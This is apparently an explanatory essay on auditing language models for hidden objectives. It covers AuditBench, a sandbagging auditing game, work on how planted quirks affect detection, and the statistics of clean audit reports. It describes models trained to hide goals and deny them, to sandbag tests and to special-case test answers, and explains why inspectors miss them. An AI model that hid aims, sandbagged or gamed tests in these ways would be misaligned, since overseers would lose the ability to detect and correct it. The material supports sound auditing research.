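The model with 52 habits was a replica of one that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Three of the four teams that investigated the original found its hidden aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Those three teams had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only use the model through its interface.

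Anyone who favours deeper access would expect this result, but four teams are a very small sample. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail, there was still a one-in-four chance that it would be the team with the least access. The game also can't show whether access to the weights or access to the data helped more. The researchers had trained the model partly on invented documents about the habits, so a team could find the answer by searching the training data. A company whose model developed a fault by accident would probably have no such documents. The game also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no models without planted faults.

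### Which tools help an automated inspector

People who have finished an auditing game know the answer, so they can't play it again with the same model. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced them with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as the researchers like.

The AuditBench benchmark consists of versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, each trained to show one of 14 behaviours. These include flattering users, promoting itself, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of keeping quiet, and the tougher one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. This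 gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target with each tool. The table shows some of the average success rates.

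| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Text completion with a helper | The target continues raw text outside the chat format; a second model writes many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with a helper | The target writes the user's next message instead of its own | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with a helper | The tool fixes the first words of the target's reply | 51.6% |
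| The same three tools without a helper | The investigator writes the prompts itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri summaries | The investigator reads summaries of conversations that another automated auditor had with the target | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked without access to activations, but they needed more control over the input than a chat window gives. Tools that read or changed activations helped most with the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing. On these models, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the tougher training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

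The overall averages don't show how much results varied between models. Text completion with a helper succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. It must have succeeded in about 31% of runs on the models that had learned from conversations, given its overall average of 58.0%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour tends to reproduce such documents when it continues raw text, so this tool was well suited to half the benchmark. On the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the tougher training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

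### Why a good tool may not help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced clear evidence of the planted behaviour when tested alone but didn't help the investigator. They called this the tool-to-agent gap and identified several reasons for it.

The investigator made poor use of its tools. In two-thirds of the runs where it had text completion without a helper, it never tried the tool. When it had prefilling, it often made the target begin with words that the target would probably have written anyway. The helper solved both problems by writing many different prompts automatically.

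Tools can also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as those with no extra tool, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering often made the target confess to misbehaviour it didn't have, and investigators then followed these false leads.

Even with good evidence, an investigator has to come up with the right hypothesis. One target model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to competitive programming, which was a strong hint, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and didn't check for this kind of cheating.

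The gap may narrow as investigators improve, since a more capable model should make better use of the same evidence. Shenoy and colleagues later reported a 59% success rate with their extra weights, against 53% for the next best tool. The current version of the AuditBench paper reports 58.0% for its best tool, so the extra weights may lead by only about one percentage point rather than six.

The investigator always submits ten guesses, so it would submit ten even about a clean model. The 58% figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that an audit would catch a fault. AuditBench is useful for comparing tools, but a regulator deciding whether to allow a release needs inspectors who can also conclude that nothing is wrong.

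### A game that the inspectors lost

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a game that did include clean models. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, for example to hide a dangerous ability. Researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and two other organisations formed a planting team and an inspecting team of three or four people each. The planting team supplied five models, two of which sandbagged on at least one test.

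To win, the inspectors had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to both sandbagging models and at most 50% to each clean model. A referee also had to find their evidence reasonably clear. The inspectors had the weights of all five models and could compare each one with a weaker model they knew was clean. In the first phase, they had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes to look for signs of deception in the activations. In the second, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models.

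| Model | Truth | Inspectors' estimate after phase 1 | After phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Clean | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Clean | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Clean | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the inspectors were right about only one model, Oak. They suspected all three clean models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase they corrected their views of Cedar and Maple but became wrong about Oak, so they were right about two of the five models.

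A common way to score such estimates is to average the squared errors, so lower scores are better. An inspector who gave every model a 50% chance would score 0.25. The real inspectors scored about 0.63 after the first phase and 0.45 after the second. The comparison is a little unfair to them, because the rules rewarded confident answers and they probably exaggerated their confidence.

Much of the inspectors' failure came from false alarms. The planting team could give its models odd but harmless habits, which made clean models look suspicious. Yew was essentially a copy of the weaker model that the inspectors knew to be clean, disguised to look larger. The inspectors expected it to be more capable than it was, so they took its ordinary mistakes for sandbagging.

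The inspectors also had good evidence that they didn't use. In the first phase, the probes pointed quite clearly to Cedar, but they had raised false alarms elsewhere, and the inspectors couldn't confirm that the probes were detecting deception.

Training worked best. The inspectors brought out Cedar's full ability by training it on just one correct answer to a test question. They ran out of time to try this on Oak, but after the game the same method raised Oak's score by 35 percentage points on the test it had been failing on purpose. Training also raised the scores of some clean models, in one case by 10 points, so a higher score didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. A tester who only wants to know what a model can do may not need to know whether it was sandbagging, and Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training as a short-term precaution.

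The result depends on how hard the planting team tries. In a practice game with simpler models, the inspectors caught one of the two sandbagging models, somewhat suspected the other, and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models and one team of inspectors are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the main game still shows that skilled people with access to the weights and several weeks' worth of working hours can do worse than a coin toss.

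Shenoy and colleagues later tried their extra weights on Cedar and Oak. The two models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of their replies, compared with 15.8% for similar models that don't sandbag. Such a reply is therefore about twice as likely from a sandbagging model. One such reply should raise an inspector's estimate that a model is sandbagging from 50% to about 68%. Further replies from the same model would add less, because they tend to repeat the same mistakes.

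### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

The main objection to all these games is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than the faults real models have. Narrow fine-tuning often leaves traces in the activations, which may make planted faults easier to find, but a planting team can also work to hide them. A model that had learned to sandbag through its own reasoning might reveal this in its chain of thought, whereas Cedar and Oak's makers trained them to sandbag directly, so the models had no need to reason about it.

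In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method matters. They gave each small model one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines whenever the conversation turned to the military. They used seven training methods for each quirk and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks from the models' activations.

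One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The table shows how often an investigator using the oracle identified the quirk.

| How the model got its quirk | Correct identifications |
|---|---|
| Average of all seven training methods | 41.1% |
| The method that worked the quirk into the data of a normal training stage | 10.8% |
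| Copied from the replies of another model with the quirk, on average | 16.3% |
| Copied from a model that had learned the quirk by comparing better and worse replies | 6.0% |

The same tool can therefore look fairly good or nearly useless, depending on the method used to make the test model. Working the quirk into a normal training stage is probably the most realistic of the seven methods, and it gave some of the lowest scores. Szablewski and colleagues expect faults from earlier stages to be even harder to find.

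They also found that the strongest results usually required a copy of the model from before it acquired the quirk, so that an inspector could look for what had changed. No such copy exists for a fault that developed gradually throughout training.

Mixing unrelated material into the training data is a popular way to make test models more realistic. In eight comparisons using the oracle, this made the quirk harder to identify in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. Rankings of the training methods also changed between quirks. The models had only about a billion weights and their quirks were harmless, so the exact percentages may not hold for deception in a large model.

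Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, examined the side effects of planting a fault. Two of the models given false beliefs about cakes expressed them equally often, but one was so damaged that it repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 models from the same collection, a tool that translates activations into likely words found the planted fault more easily in models that had kept more of their general knowledge and conversational ability. So a fault isn't always easier to find when planting it has damaged the model.

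Wang and colleagues then built models with biases in medical reasoning, such as recommending low doses for Asian patients. Among models with a racial bias, one of the tools detected more of the bias in those that had kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models with a gender bias, less of the bias was detected in those that had kept more of their conversational ability. These correlations point in different directions, so inspectors can't correct for unrealistic test models by lowering their detection rates by a fixed amount. It is safer to plant the same fault in several ways and report the detection rate for each.

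### What a clean report is worth

If inspectors find nine out of ten planted faults, their observed detection rate is 90%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval for their true rate runs from about 55% to 99.7%. Inspectors with a true rate of 55% would find at least nine out of ten about 2.5% of the time, and inspectors with a true rate of 99.7% would miss at least one about as often.

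Inspectors who find every planted fault may still miss others, just as a system that passes a long run of tests may still have rare failures. Finding all of 20 planted faults rules out only miss rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence (0.86<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.05).

These calculations assume that the planted faults are a random sample of the faults in real systems, and nobody has such a sample. Repeating a test on the same models doesn't help much. AuditBench's investigator made 896 attempts with each tool (16 on each of 56 models), but the models share only 14 behaviours, so the results are precise for those 14 but are much weaker evidence about any others.

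The meaning of a clean report also depends on how likely a fault was beforehand. Let p be that prior chance, d the share of faults that inspectors find, and f the share of sound systems on which they raise a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the system has a fault is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The earlier example had 1,000 systems, 100 of them faulty, and no false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, inspectors clear 855 of the 900 sound systems. If they find 80% of the faults, they also clear 20 faulty systems, so the chance of a fault after a clean report is 20 / 875, or 2.3%. If they find only 30%, they clear 70 faulty systems, and the chance is 70 / 925, or 7.6%. The risk was 10% before inspection, so weeks of work by the weaker inspectors lower it by only 2.4 percentage points.

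The next table gives the chance of a fault after a clean report for other prior chances, with the same false-alarm rate.

| Prior chance of a fault | Inspectors find 30% | Inspectors find 80% | Inspectors find 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 7.6% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% | 5% |

People often disagree about the prior chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim, and inspection alone can't settle the disagreement. Someone who thinks half of all advanced models have one should still be worried after a clean report from inspectors who find 80% of such aims, while someone who starts at 1% will find the same report very reassuring. If inspectors publish their detection and false-alarm rates, both readers can calculate the remaining risk from their own starting estimates.

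False alarms matter most when the inspectors report a fault. Suppose they examine 900 sound systems and 100 faulty ones. With a 5% false-alarm rate, they flag 45 of the sound systems. If they also find 80 of the faulty ones, 64% of their alarms are correct (80 out of 125). If they find only 30, 40% are correct. With a 50% false-alarm rate, they would flag 450 sound systems. Even if they found 80 of the faulty ones, only about 15% of their alarms would be correct, and a developer would soon learn to ignore them.

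A second team can help a great deal if it misses different faults from the first. Suppose two teams each find 80% of faults, and each clears a sound system 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss only 4% of the faults, and two clean reports lower a prior 10% chance of a fault to about 0.5%. If both teams use the same tools and make the same errors, the chance stays at 2.3%, the same as after one clean report.

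AuditBench suggests that different methods miss different faults. When the planted fault was deferring to users even when they are wrong, the investigator noticed it in 41 of 64 runs with the Petri summaries and 17 of 64 with ordinary chat. When the fault was withholding information to protect animals, the investigator noticed it in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries and 60 of 64 with chat.

### Whether inspection can be reliable enough

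In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Amodei argued that looking inside models might make it possible to block every trick for extracting dangerous information from them, whereas outside testers can only find these tricks one by one. Many people who work on AI safety argue similarly about deception, saying that a clever model can tell its testers whatever they want to hear but would have much more trouble faking its internal processes.

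Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, says he no longer believes this. He accepts that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence, but thinks people who make this argument hold interpretability to a lower standard. Interpretability tools also make errors, partly because networks store many concepts in the same units. They are much better suited to finding a deceptive mechanism than to showing that there isn't one, because an inspector who finds nothing may have missed it.

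He uses "highly reliable" to mean something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. That is a demanding standard. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than one fault in 1,000, inspectors would have to find about 3,000 realistic planted faults in a row. No published game comes close to this.

One commenter suggested that inspectors could avoid having to prove a negative. If they understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out whatever might be hiding in the rest. This is sound in principle, but nobody yet understands a model that well. Another commenter answered that no explanation so far accounts for more than about 20 to 50% of even the small parts of networks that researchers have tried to explain.

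A stronger reply is that companies put far more effort into training commercial models to sound friendly and harmless than researchers put into training test models to do so. A commercial model's words may therefore be a worse guide to what it has learned than a test model's words, which would make its internals relatively more informative. This is a good reason not to conclude from AuditBench that prompting will always beat reading activations. But the benchmark doesn't directly support relying on activations either, since both kinds of tool did badly on the models with the toughest training.

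In the LessWrong discussion of *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, another commenter suggests that developers might only need to know whether deception is common and rising from one model to the next, or rare and falling. This would be easier than finding every instance, but it would still require a measure that works equally well on each new model. The experiments with quirks give reason to doubt that current tools provide one.

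Nanda recommends keeping interpretability and combining it with other imperfect methods, such as reading the chain of thought and setting traps for the model, because methods that fail in different ways catch more together. The calculation for two teams supports him, as long as the teams make different errors. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he called himself "a big convert to probes", which were also the most promising method in the first phase of the sandbagging game. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he explained that his team at Google DeepMind had stopped aiming for a complete understanding of models and now prefers work that it can test on today's systems.

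He is right about current methods, and the experiments since his essay have mostly strengthened his case. His standard of 99.9% is appropriate for a safeguard that must work alone against a catastrophe. When less is at stake, inspectors who find 80% of faults would still cut the risk by about three-quarters, if anyone could show that they find 80% of real faults.

Cryptographic theory also sets a limit in principle, since under standard assumptions a model can contain faults that no efficient inspection could find.

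### What an audit report must state

Readers can't judge how far to trust a clean report unless the inspectors disclose how they reached it. The table lists the minimum that inspectors should disclose, based on the calculations and experiments.

| What the report must state | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The contract, and the kinds of fault the inspectors looked for | Success at finding flattery doesn't carry over to backdoors |
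| The exact model and the system around it, with hashes and instructions | The finding may not hold for another version |
| The access, time and information the inspectors had, and what the developer refused or redacted | The strength of a clean finding depends on them |
| The tools, and the instructions and background material of any automated inspector | Automated inspectors can give different results in a different set-up |
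| The number of faults planted and found, for each kind of fault | The reader can calculate a confidence interval |
| Who planted the faults, and how | The training method can change the detection rate several times over |
| The number of clean models examined and wrongly flagged | Without it, nobody can interpret an alarm |
| What counted as a finding, and every suspicion the inspectors couldn't resolve | Finding a symptom is easier than finding its cause |

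*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) shows why the entry on automated inspectors matters. Its experiments gave automated auditors different resources, including a codebase, before they investigated coding agents for sycophancy, cheating and compliance with harmful instructions. The paper warns that what an auditor draws out of a model can depend on the context the auditor starts with. Two teams could use the same auditor on the same model and reach different conclusions because one supplied more background.

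The central passage of a good report on the coding assistant from the earlier examples might read: "The inspectors had the weights for four weeks and looked for backdoors that insert security holes. In blind trials on similar models, they found 16 of 20 backdoors that another team had planted using three methods, and wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. They found no backdoor in the assistant."

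A reader who had put the chance of a backdoor at 10% could then lower it to about 2.3%. The trials were small, so the reader should also try less favourable rates. The 95% intervals run from 56% to 94% for the detection rate and from 0.1% to 25% for the false-alarm rate. The worst ends of both intervals give a remaining chance of about 6%, and the best ends give about 0.6%. If the report stated only that the inspectors had found no backdoor, the reader could not calculate any of these figures.
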